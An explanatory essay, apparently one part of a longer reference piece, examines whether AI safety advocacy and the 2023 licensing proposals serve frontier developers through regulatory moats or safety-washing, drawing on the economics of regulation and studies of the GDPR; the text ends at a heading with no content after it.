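# Does AI safety advocacy serve the companies it is meant to restrain? Regulatory moats and safety-washing

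## What are AI safety advocates accused of?

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public that advanced AI could do serious harm, and to get them to act. Its advocates include academics, nonprofit campaigners, some politicians and, unusually for a movement that wants to restrain an industry, many of that industry's own employees and executives. They worry about dangers ranging from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems that escape human control. They ask for tests before a model's release, government licences, outside audits and, in some cases, a complete halt to development. Most of this advocacy is aimed at frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

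Those same companies endorse much of the agenda. They publish safety research and make voluntary commitments (public pledges that no law enforces), and some have asked governments to regulate them. Critics offer three explanations. The first is that the rules would hurt the companies' rivals more than the companies themselves. The second is that safety work makes a dangerous race look respectable. The third is that pledges and research cost less than real caution and look much the same from outside. The people who give these explanations agree on little else, and the explanations are less compatible than they first seem. Most of the ideas needed to sort them out come from the economics of regulation and are older than modern AI.

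### Why an industry might ask for rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler proposed that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This differs from the usual account, in which the state steps in to limit the damage a market does. Stigler began with the government's power to coerce, which firms lack. An industry can try to use that power to obtain cash subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitute products (butter makers would like to suppress margarine), or fix prices with legal backing.

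The use of regulation that matters for AI is keeping new firms out. Stigler argued that an industry would prefer this to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that each claim a share, leaving less for the original firms, while a barrier to entry protects their benefit. His evidence came from industries that were regulated when he wrote. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

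People who cite Stigler's article against AI safety laws tend to leave out its study of truck weight limits. In the early 1930s all 48 American states capped the weight of trucks, and the railroads, which were losing business to trucks, had reason to want low caps. Stigler found higher caps where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. But road quality is a public concern, since heavy trucks wreck weak highways. The limits therefore responded to both a competitor's interest and a real hazard, and nobody could have distinguished the two just from knowing that the railroads liked the limits.

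The other part concerns which firms in an industry gain. Stigler thought that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. His theory therefore doesn't imply that regulation favors the biggest firms, and that claim about AI needs a separate argument.

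Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although the two have become hard to separate. An essay in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses, citing the famous sentence as the main example. Another economist, Sam Peltzman, offered a more moderate version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he observed that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it far more easily than a small innovator, but few people conclude from this that drug testing is illegitimate.

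Stigler's theory didn't explain how rules that enrich incumbents win support, since no politician defends a rule to voters on those grounds. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gave an answer that now comes up constantly in arguments about AI. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for a federal price council in the 1970s, he expected businesses to be united against costly rules, but some were afraid he would get the rules removed. He named his model after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, because the laws shut their competitors for a day.

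The two groups never have to meet. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle wrote that the Baptists supply the moral case and monitor enforcement, while the bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. He added that bootleggers care far more about the details of a rule than about its principle. They would never back a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, which Baptists might well want, because they would lose their customers.

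Yandle's best example is the 1977 amendment of American clean air law, which required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean, low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because a plant that had to pay for a scrubber anyway had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. A law that capped emissions and let each plant choose how to meet the cap would also have pleased environmentalists, but it would not have helped the eastern mines. Yandle took such details as clues that a rule also served an industry: requiring a particular technology when a limit on emissions would be enough, setting stricter demands for new firms than for old ones, and including grandfather clauses, which exempt whatever already exists.

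### Capture by entry barriers, capture by weak rules

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on the social science literature to define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This is narrower than everyday use, in which the term can mean almost any suspicious closeness between a company and a government. Under the paper's definition, a bad law that legislators wrote without any help from industry isn't capture, and neither is a good law that companies lobbied for. Some industry involvement is desirable on this view, because companies know things about their systems that officials don't.

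(That dependence on company knowledge is also the usual explanation of why AI is prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal critique of hasty technology regulation, describes policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and turn for expertise to dominant firms with a stake in the answer.)

The outcomes that Wei and colleagues list as possible capture include regulation that creates high barriers to entry, regulation too weak to protect the public, and no regulation at all. In capture by entry barriers, established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. This gives them a regulatory moat, which is a competitive advantage a firm has because its rivals find a rule harder to meet. In capture by weak rules, firms get rules blocked, weakened or delayed, or persuade the government to leave the matter to them.

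The two forms of the accusation imply opposite lobbying. A developer that wants a moat would push for demanding requirements, preferably with large fixed costs, and resist exemptions for small companies. A developer that wants weak rules would fight those requirements, ask for longer deadlines and narrower definitions, and recommend self-regulation. If large developers spend their money on defeating strict bills, that is evidence against the moat theory, at least for those bills, and supports the critics who worry about weak rules.

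A company's support for a bill reveals little unless we know what the company thought would happen otherwise. A developer that endorses a light reporting law may want to burden its rivals, may hope to head off something stricter, or may simply think the law is sensible. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, describes the general problem in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review. Anyone can observe lobbying, but to show that it influenced a regulator, one has to estimate what the regulator would have done without it. Whether an industry benefited also depends on what the outcome is compared with. If it talks a regulator down from a rule costing tens of billions of dollars to one costing billions, it has gained compared with the harsher rule but lost compared with no rule.

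Coglianese also remarks that the political left tends to see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while the right tends to see it in strict laws that burden small firms. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI governance use "capture" to mean only the entry-barrier form, although the experts they interviewed worried mainly about rules that are too weak. That worry matches what scholars of regulation think about other industries. Moss and Carpenter judge that pressure to shrink regulation, which they call "corrosive capture", is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it. Nobody has a count, so their judgment is uncertain. Still, it means that seeking a regulatory moat should not be the default explanation when a company lobbies lawmakers.

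### Where "safety-washing" comes from

The other accusation, safety-washing, has its roots in "greenwashing". Jay Westerveld coined that term after considering the notices in hotel bathrooms that ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. The hotels saved money on laundry, and Westerveld concluded that profit was often the real objective. Animal welfare campaigners later used "humanewashing" to describe practices such as putting a picture of a pretty farmyard on a carton of factory-farmed eggs. "Ethics-washing" applied the idea to AI, describing companies that paid lip service to ethical principles while ignoring or even undercutting them.

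"Safety-washing" is presenting conduct, products or research as making AI safer when they do little or nothing for safety. An early statement of the idea appeared on the discussion forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI safety researchers. The accusation started with people who thought the danger was real and suspected companies of faking a response. The warning signs discussed on the forum included a company choosing whichever approach to safety suits it, or setting up a safety team, showing it off to journalists and giving it little power. Safety-washing was expected to cause confusion and also to weaken the incentive for real safety work, because a company that can win public approval with the label alone has less reason to make its AI safer.

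Almost at once, the forum saw the objection that there is no agreed standard for judging "safety-washing", and it still has force. An investigator can measure a factory's emissions or inspect a henhouse, but researchers disagree about what making AI safe would involve. Some count stopping a chatbot from producing hateful text as safety work, while others consider it a distraction from preventing catastrophe. "Safety-washing" can therefore become an insult for anyone whose research priorities differ from one's own. The charge is much stronger when it concerns a specific promise, because the company can then be judged by a standard it set itself.

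### Three charges and the people who make them

The *entrenchment* charge is that safety rules protect large developers from competition. In 2023 the loudest accusers were investors and companies with a stake in open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and modify them. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations. They cite corporate accusers whose claims seem to serve their own interests, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its co-founder Marc Andreessen, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would have to comply with new rules, Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, and Meta was giving its own models away at the time.

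Free-market think tanks make the same charge, with more theory and less money at stake. The R Street Institute applies Yandle's model, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, and calls many of the advocates "undoubtedly sincere". It argues that the developers want protection because competition is hurting them. Leadership at the frontier has passed back and forth among five or six companies, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. This makes a decent case that incumbents would like protection, but it doesn't show that any of them got it, and R Street names no AI rule that a developer obtained in this way.

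R Street, which prefers markets to regulators in general, proposes private governance as a remedy, with insurers, standards bodies and the industry itself setting most of the rules. But a company that wanted weak rules would also welcome this, so a remedy for one form of capture could lead to the other. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues against a central AI regulator, but it observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulatory structures "rather than seeking to erect new regulatory moats", which does not fit well with the moat theory.

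The *legitimation* charge is that safety work makes the race to build more powerful AI look responsible. It comes mainly from people who want the race to stop. They argue that a respected safety team helps a company recruit researchers who would otherwise stay away, that the presence of those researchers reassures officials and the public, and that the added staff and trust help the company build dangerous AI sooner. Some advocates of a moratorium complain that the existence of such teams has placated the safety community. The argument applies even if the research is good and nobody is lying, because better research reassures people more.

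Advocates of a halt have no product to sell, but they compete with more company-friendly safety groups for donors, recruits and attention, and their strategy looks stronger if working with developers turns out to do harm. Deepak P (2024) makes a related complaint that focuses on structural injustice, with little reference to human extinction. *AI Safety* criticises what its author sees as hype driven by governments and corporations, and warns that the agenda may normalise exploitative AI by giving it "a veneer of safety".

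The *cover* charge is that pledges and research protect a company's reputation while it does what it would have done anyway. It comes from worried insiders and from critics of corporate power, who see safety talk as one of many ways companies manage criticism. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes how technology companies sponsor academic conferences on the harms of algorithms and come out looking socially responsible. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explicitly anti-capitalist approach to AI policy. These critics' motives are more political than financial, although scholars who study present-day harms also compete with AI safety for grants and legislators' attention.

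Birhane and colleagues also sorted the mechanisms of capture into 27 types and marked 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest forbids it. These are all arguments for weak rules, and none of them invokes safety. The count reflects how journalists cover the industry, and the researchers state that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Still, it is telling that some of the industry's fiercest critics, when they looked for capture, mostly found companies arguing against regulation.

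### Good motives and convenient profits

Most safety advocates probably mean what they say, as their defenders often reply, but this answers none of the charges. In Yandle's model, the Baptists have to be sincere, because a campaign that everybody knew to be a front would persuade nobody. A licence that costs ten million dollars will keep out a start-up with five million, whatever the intentions of the people who proposed it. The legitimation charge doesn't involve bad motives. Even the cover charge, which seems to require deception, can apply to a chief executive who believes every word of a pledge when signing it and drops it two years later when it becomes expensive.

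Accusers make the opposite mistake when they assume that whoever gained from a rule caused it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in the collection of studies *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars have done this for decades. One of their examples is a federal standard for cotton dust in textile mills. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and an economist inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. They may have, but their silence is also consistent with the rule surviving through inertia, the difficulty of changing American law, or public support.

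Yandle's own story of the spotted owl offers better evidence. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed millions of acres of federal forest to logging in order to protect the bird. Lumber prices soared, and quarterly earnings rose by 81 percent at the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had plenty of trees of its own. That gain alone would be only luck, but Yandle adds a suspicious detail from the *Wall Street Journal*: the company had employed biologists to search for owl habitat, though not on its own land. This is hard to explain unless the company hoped to profit from the restrictions. The definition of capture also requires that the policy be bad for the public, and the company's conduct doesn't settle whether protecting the owl was.

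The same standard should apply to the accusers. If an investor would profit from the defeat of a safety law, the investor's claims should be checked, but the financial interest is no reason to think they are false.

Each charge can be tested by comparing its predictions with what happens, and lobbying is the best evidence for telling the charges apart. The entrenchment charge implies that developers want strict binding rules, whereas the cover charge implies that they offer pledges to avoid such rules. One company therefore can't easily be guilty of both over the same bill, though it could be over different bills, and different companies may want different things. The legitimation charge is the hardest to test because most of what it predicts would also happen if safety work were simply useful.

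| Charge | Text of the rules | Lobbying | Markets | Company conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | High fixed costs or licences that reach small and open-weight developers; easier terms for existing firms | Large developers push for strict rules and resist exemptions for rivals | Fewer new entrants once the rule applies; leaders keep their share | Large developers already do most of what the rule demands |
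| Legitimation | Tests and reports that leave the pace of development alone | Developers back safety measures and oppose halts or caps | Money, staff and customers move to developers with a name for safety | Safety work may be genuine, and ever more capable models follow on schedule |
| Cover | Voluntary pledges, or laws that restate them with little enforcement | Developers cite their pledges as a reason to avoid binding rules | Customers and investors reward the claim whether or not practice matches it | Promises soften or lapse when keeping them becomes expensive |

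## How can a safety rule protect large developers from competitors?

A safety rule can protect a large developer even when it costs that developer money, as long as it costs competitors more. Economists first worked this out for antitrust cases. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares two ways a dominant firm can deal with smaller ones. It can use predatory pricing, selling at a loss until they give up and hoping to recover the money later, or it can raise their costs. Raising their costs pays off sooner and doesn't require large cash reserves. A rival with higher costs sells less straight away, so the dominant firm can raise its price or take the customers whether or not the rival ever closes. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

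Their model has one large firm that sets the price and many small ones that follow it. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. They supply less, some of their customers turn to the large firm, and the price goes up. The large firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. The model gives the price rise as:

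price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + demand elasticity ÷ (rivals' market share × rivals' supply elasticity)]

The elasticities measure how strongly buyers and small rivals respond to a change in price. If a leader has half the market for access to AI models, demand elasticity is 1 and the rivals' supply elasticity is 2, the bracket comes to 2. A rule that adds $2 to the rivals' cost of processing a million words then raises the price by $1, and a leader whose own cost rises by 40 cents is 60 cents better off on every million words. The price would rise by the full $2 if buyers would pay any price, but not at all if they would leave at the slightest increase, in which case the leader would bear its own higher cost without being able to charge more.

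Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the theory to rules that firms obtain from governments. They found that an industry can profit even from a rule that raises every firm's marginal cost, because the rule makes all the firms cut output, much as a cartel would. They also suggested a way to screen out rules that firms didn't seek for this purpose. If a rule isn't a plausible way to raise rivals' costs and earn monopoly profits, we can reject that motive. A rule that the screen doesn't clear may still be a good one, as drug testing is.

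### A cost that doesn't grow with the firm

Much of what AI safety laws require costs a small company about as much as a large one. A company has to write a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities and report incidents, however many customers it has. Suppose this work costs $5 million a year, enough for about a dozen well-paid specialists. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first with no exemption and then with one for companies whose revenue is below $500 million.

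| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $499 million | 1% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The middle column gives the usual argument for a regulatory moat, which is right as far as it goes but doesn't show that the leader gains. A flat yearly cost doesn't change the cost of answering one more query, so a rival that stays in business has no reason to supply less. The rival and the leader each end the year $5 million poorer. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output.

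A flat cost helps the leader only when it drives a competitor out or stops one from starting. Salop and Scheffman allowed for this, and Salop and colleagues added that a potential entrant considers its average cost when deciding whether to enter. Anyone who accuses a developer of using paperwork to keep out competitors therefore needs to identify a company that the $5 million would drive out or keep out, and whose absence would let the leader charge more. A company with $10 million in revenue easily meets the first condition but will often fail the second, because many AI companies of that size are the leaders' customers and build products on their models.

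Revenue can also be a misleading measure of whether an AI developer can afford to comply with a rule. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had anything to sell. A $5 million compliance cost would have been infinite as a share of its revenue, but only half a percent of the money it had raised.

In a widely cited 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft. They estimated that the quality management system for a high-risk use, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. For a software company with €1 million in annual revenue, the setup alone would take between a fifth and a third of a year's revenue, which could well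 be enough to keep it out of the market.

For a frontier developer, the cost of compliance should be compared with the cost of training. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. The example's $5 million a year for compliance is 0.5% of a $1 billion run. The European figures are for makers of specialised products, so they don't establish what a frontier safety law costs. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, a year's compliance would cost 5% as much as one such run.

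### Who falls above the line

Lawmakers usually address the burden on small firms with a coverage threshold. California's SB 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of affiliated companies. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of such a threshold. The $10 million company pays nothing and gains slightly on the leaders, whose costs have risen.

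The remaining burden falls on mid-sized challengers. A company with $600 million in revenue pays 0.8 percent of it, more than 80 times the share that a $50 billion company pays. A company that crosses the threshold by growing from $499 million to $501 million takes in $2 million more and pays $5 million more. It might put off growing, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department, and a sale would produce the kind of concentration that the exemption was meant to avoid. Still, a company of that size can absorb costs of 1 percent of revenue, so the burden is a nuisance but hardly a moat.

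Fixed thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, by contrast cover more developers as training runs grow. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 applies from 10²⁶. (The failed California bill SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with one for training cost.) Suppose that a law sets the threshold at the size of today's largest run, and that every developer's runs grow fourfold each year. A developer that now uses a tenth of the leader's compute would cross the threshold in about 20 months. One that uses a hundredth would cross it in a little over three years, and one that uses a thousandth in about five. A law aimed at one or two giants would then cover companies that nobody had in mind when it passed, without being amended.

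Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. They estimated that an indexed threshold, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

Indexing therefore removes most of the growing burden on smaller developers. But it has a serious drawback, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how it ranks against other models. If a model trained this year can help somebody make a pathogen, an equally capable one will still be able to in four years, when it may be far below an indexed threshold. And better algorithms will probably let developers reach that capability with less compute. A cost threshold is a partial solution. As computing gets cheaper each year, poorer developers can afford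 a training run of a given size, but a dollar threshold exempts them until they spend a large sum. Adding a revenue test, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, has a similar effect.

Lawmakers could also let a regulator change the compute threshold. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson doubts in *Law Proofing the Future* that this works well in practice. He argues that rulemaking has accumulated so many procedures and legal risks that agencies avoid it and their rules become outdated. If he's right, a fixed threshold will usually stay in place after the circumstances that justified it have changed, and it will burden smaller developers even if the drafters never meant it to.

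Who bears the burden of a safety rule depends on a company's role as well as its size. A law can put its duties on the company that trains a base model or on the company that adapts it for, say, medical use. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models this choice using game theory. In the model, badly designed minimum requirements can make AI less safe overall, because the base model's developer does less once the law requires the company adapting it to do more. This would suit a large developer very well, without excluding anyone from the market. Better-designed rules in the same model improve safety and leave both companies better off.

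### Permission, borrowed standards, open weights and delay

The other routes don't depend on a bill that a small firm can't pay, and thresholds do less to block some of them.

A requirement to get permission before selling a model is the closest AI equivalent of the airline and trucking certificates in Stigler's article. A newcomer has to assemble evidence, apply, answer objections and wait for approval before it can sell anything. Ordinary compliance costs are predictable, but an application can be refused, which makes investors nervous. Existing firms can also use the process to argue that a competitor isn't ready. If the rule exempts models already on the market, the leading developers don't need approval for the models they already sell. Still, approving an unsafe product can do more harm than keeping out a competitor.

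Standards can have a similar effect when lawmakers copy them from what the leaders already do, because the leaders then have almost no extra cost while everyone else has to change. Dickinson thinks early laws in general may lock in early designs and stifle experiments. In AI, the danger would be a rule that prescribes one company's testing method when a different method might work as well or better, much as the 1977 clean air law required scrubbers.

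A law that requires what the leading developers already do is more likely to exclude competitors if the practice is hard to copy. If the law requires a published safety framework, competitors can read the leaders' frameworks for free and borrow the structure that the leaders paid to develop. A duty to protect model weights against a hostile state's intelligence service is harder to meet, because it requires hardware, staff and habits that a company can't get by reading another company's documents. But the public might badly want the weights protected.

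Open-weight developers face a more serious problem, which is more about control than money. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, monitor their use or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. A law that requires developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, or to monitor every user, therefore effectively bans open weights, even if it never mentions them. A company that sells access through its own servers can comply easily. It may also benefit substantially, because a free model that is nearly as good limits what anyone can charge for a closed one. Unlike the flat fee, this kind of rule removes competitors that hold down the leaders' prices.

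Nobody can take back an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, which makes the shutdown duty impossible to meet but is also why people worry about these models. So we can't tell from the text of such a rule whether its backers feared the models or the competition, just as we couldn't with the truck weight limits. We can still check whether they tried to limit the damage to open-weight developers. A drafter who wants safety without a ban on open weights can confine shutdown duties to the copies that a developer controls and rely more on testing before release.

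A safety review can protect a large developer by delaying competitors' products. Suppose a review takes six months and a start-up with no product to sell spends $20 million a month. The wait costs it $120 million, far more than the paperwork. The leader must also wait to release its new model, but it can keep selling the old one. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a leader with a better model ready loses six months of sales from it, which may exceed the start-up's $120 million. Delay protects a leader most reliably when the challenger's next model would have overtaken the leader's.

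### What Europe's data protection law did to competition

No AI safety law is old enough to show long-run effects on market structure, so people on both sides use examples from other industries. The most common is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which authorities began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It applies to small firms as well as large ones, and to firms outside Europe that serve people inside it.

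Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they used software that posed as a visitor from France to visit more than 27,000 leading websites and record which vendors' domains each site contacted. A week after enforcement began, the number of links between sites and vendors had fallen by 15 percent, and three quarters of that drop came within a two-day window around the deadline. Sites were more likely to keep the big vendors. Concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. The change was sharpest among advertising vendors, where use fell by 24 percent and concentration rose by 25.3 percent.

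The mechanism is interesting, because it wasn't the one in the table above. Small vendors didn't have to collapse under their own compliance bills. Their *customers* dropped them. Concentration also rose regardless of whether sites asked visitors for consent, so the choices of ordinary users don't explain it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large vendor because its product is better, or because it seems likelier to comply with the law and so exposes the site to less legal risk. One can easily imagine a hospital choosing an AI supplier in the same way, and an exemption for small developers wouldn't help much if buyers took it as a sign that nobody had checked them. (It might even hurt.)

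Penalties seem to have mattered too. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that this is because fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked a large fine to serve a small part of its audience.

However, the effect had mostly gone away by the end of 2018. Overall vendor use and concentration had returned to where they were before the law, and only advertising remained more concentrated, by 6.3 percent. Vendor use had been growing for more than a decade and the study had no clean control group, so some of the rebound may be growth that would have happened anyway. Websites may also have stopped worrying about the law, since regulators issued no fines in this sector until the end of 2020. The data cover who supplied whom, but not prices. The study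 shows a sudden move towards large vendors at the deadline, but not whether strict enforcement would have made that move permanent.

The use of vendors that sell privacy compliance more than doubled, which is a small piece of evidence on the other side. These vendors spread the fixed cost of compliance over many buyers. If a similar market develops for AI testing, the $5 million in the example could fall considerably for small firms.

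Evidence on mobile apps supports the entrenchment charge much better than the vendor study does, because it shows newcomers staying away. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to GDPR, and found that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Fewer entrants means fewer chances of an unexpected success, and the paper estimated that in the long run users lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

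But an app is very different from a frontier model. One person can write an app in a few weeks, so a modest legal burden may be the largest cost of the project. The app study is a good guide to what could happen to small companies that build specialised products on somebody else's model, particularly where a law regulates those products regardless of company size, but not to the effects of laws that start at 10²⁶ operations and half a billion dollars of revenue. The vendor study is more applicable because AI companies also sell to cautious businesses, although the frontier laws, unlike the GDPR, place duties on developers and none on most of their customers.

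### Is AI unusually easy to capture?

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that the field of AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture. He points to the technical complexity of AI, the size of the stakes and the concentration of power in a few large companies. He is also unimpressed by several proposals for preventing capture.

His reasons are coherent. The familiar one is that AI is complex, so officials depend on what the companies know. When the stakes are said to include catastrophe, anyone who asks whether a rule is too strict sounds reckless. When there are only a few firms, each stands to gain enough to make lobbying worthwhile, while the cost is spread so thinly that the public will hardly notice. Many people also fit Yandle's category of Baptists, since 62 to 79 percent favour AI regulation in various surveys. The R Street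 Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and only 25 percent rated the benefits that way.

These arguments show that large developers may have an opportunity to use safety rules against competitors, but they also need a motive. The concentration that Metcalf worries about weakens that motive. Companies that want to build a frontier model already need enormous quantities of specialised chips, data centres to put them in and researchers who can command very high pay. An extra $5 million in compliance costs won't keep out a competitor that can afford a billion-dollar training run. It would be odd for large developers to spend much political capital on raising the cost of entry by half a percent. They would gain far more from the other form of capture, in which they are left alone.

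The bidding model of Salop and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. In the case they analysed, firms that want a favourable rule have to outbid those that would lose by it. In most of the industries Stigler studied, the losers were small truckers or would-be airlines. The losers from a strict AI rule might include Meta and the venture capital firms that invest in start-ups, which can afford lobbyists too. Under these conditions, the model predicts a rule that maximises the profits of the whole industry. That is also a concern, but a different one from a developer using the law to drive a competitor out of business.

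The argument from compute and capital fails for competitors that don't have to spend what the leaders spend. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million in rented computing time. The true cost was much higher, because that figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Even so, a company in that position would notice a $5 million compliance bill, and it could not comply with a duty to recall its weights. Low-cost followers like this are the rivals a moat would be worth building against. A rule that covers only the largest and richest developers would mostly not apply to them, but a licence requirement for all capable models, or a duty to control copies after release, would burden them heavily.

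## Were the licensing proposals of 2023 an attempt to shut out rivals?

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published its own licensing plan. Critics soon accused the industry's leaders of trying to keep out new competitors.

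If Yandle was right, a motive to shut out rivals should show in the details of the proposals, and four texts from 2023 are detailed enough to be worth comparing.

### Who would have needed a licence

Altman described his plan in answers to different senators (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Before release, models would have to pass set tests, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check the results. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should be, Altman said the computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but he would prefer to go by capabilities. The two he suggested offhand were influencing people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

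Altman wanted regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with a lighter framework for start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences he had in mind were for much more capable future systems, and that existing models didn't need them. Six days later, he and two other OpenAI founders repeated in a blog post that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

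Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop or deploy a highly capable model, and to run the model in a licensed data centre. Microsoft described these models as a small class at the frontier. It left the threshold to governments, but offered its "specialized knowledge" to help define it.

The most cautious proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), treated licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside self-regulation and penalties for breaking the rules. A developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one, since thieves could steal a model before its release or the company could use it internally without selling it. The paper considered licensing warranted only for the riskiest work and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden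 developers excessively.

Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer: four with OpenAI (one of them also a university professor), two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI. A ninth worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. The authors stated that being listed did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer.

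Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released the fourth text, a one-page framework, in September. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Their licences would have depended on testing before deployment, risk management and incident reporting. Unlike Altman's plan, the framework would have covered a product that OpenAI was already selling. The senators also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported the licensing regime and called it a sensible balance.

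| Proposal | Who would need a licence | For what | Small and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May | Developers above a capability threshold, or a compute threshold as the easier substitute | Developing and releasing a model | Lighter rules below the threshold |
| Microsoft, May | Developers of highly capable models, and operators of the data centres they use | Training and deployment | Depends on a threshold that governments would set |
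| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Developers of frontier models that could cause severe harm | Wide deployment, perhaps development | Subsidies and light burdens for new entrants |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Developers of models like GPT-4, or of models for high-risk uses | Developing such models | No exemption |

The first three plans each had a threshold that would have exempted most small developers. None of the four would have exempted an open-weight model powerful enough to cross the threshold. A start-up affects OpenAI's prices only once it has nearly caught up, which is about when it would need a licence. So Altman's exemptions count against the moat theory, but less than they seem to, because they covered the competitors that least threatened OpenAI.

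### The case against the companies

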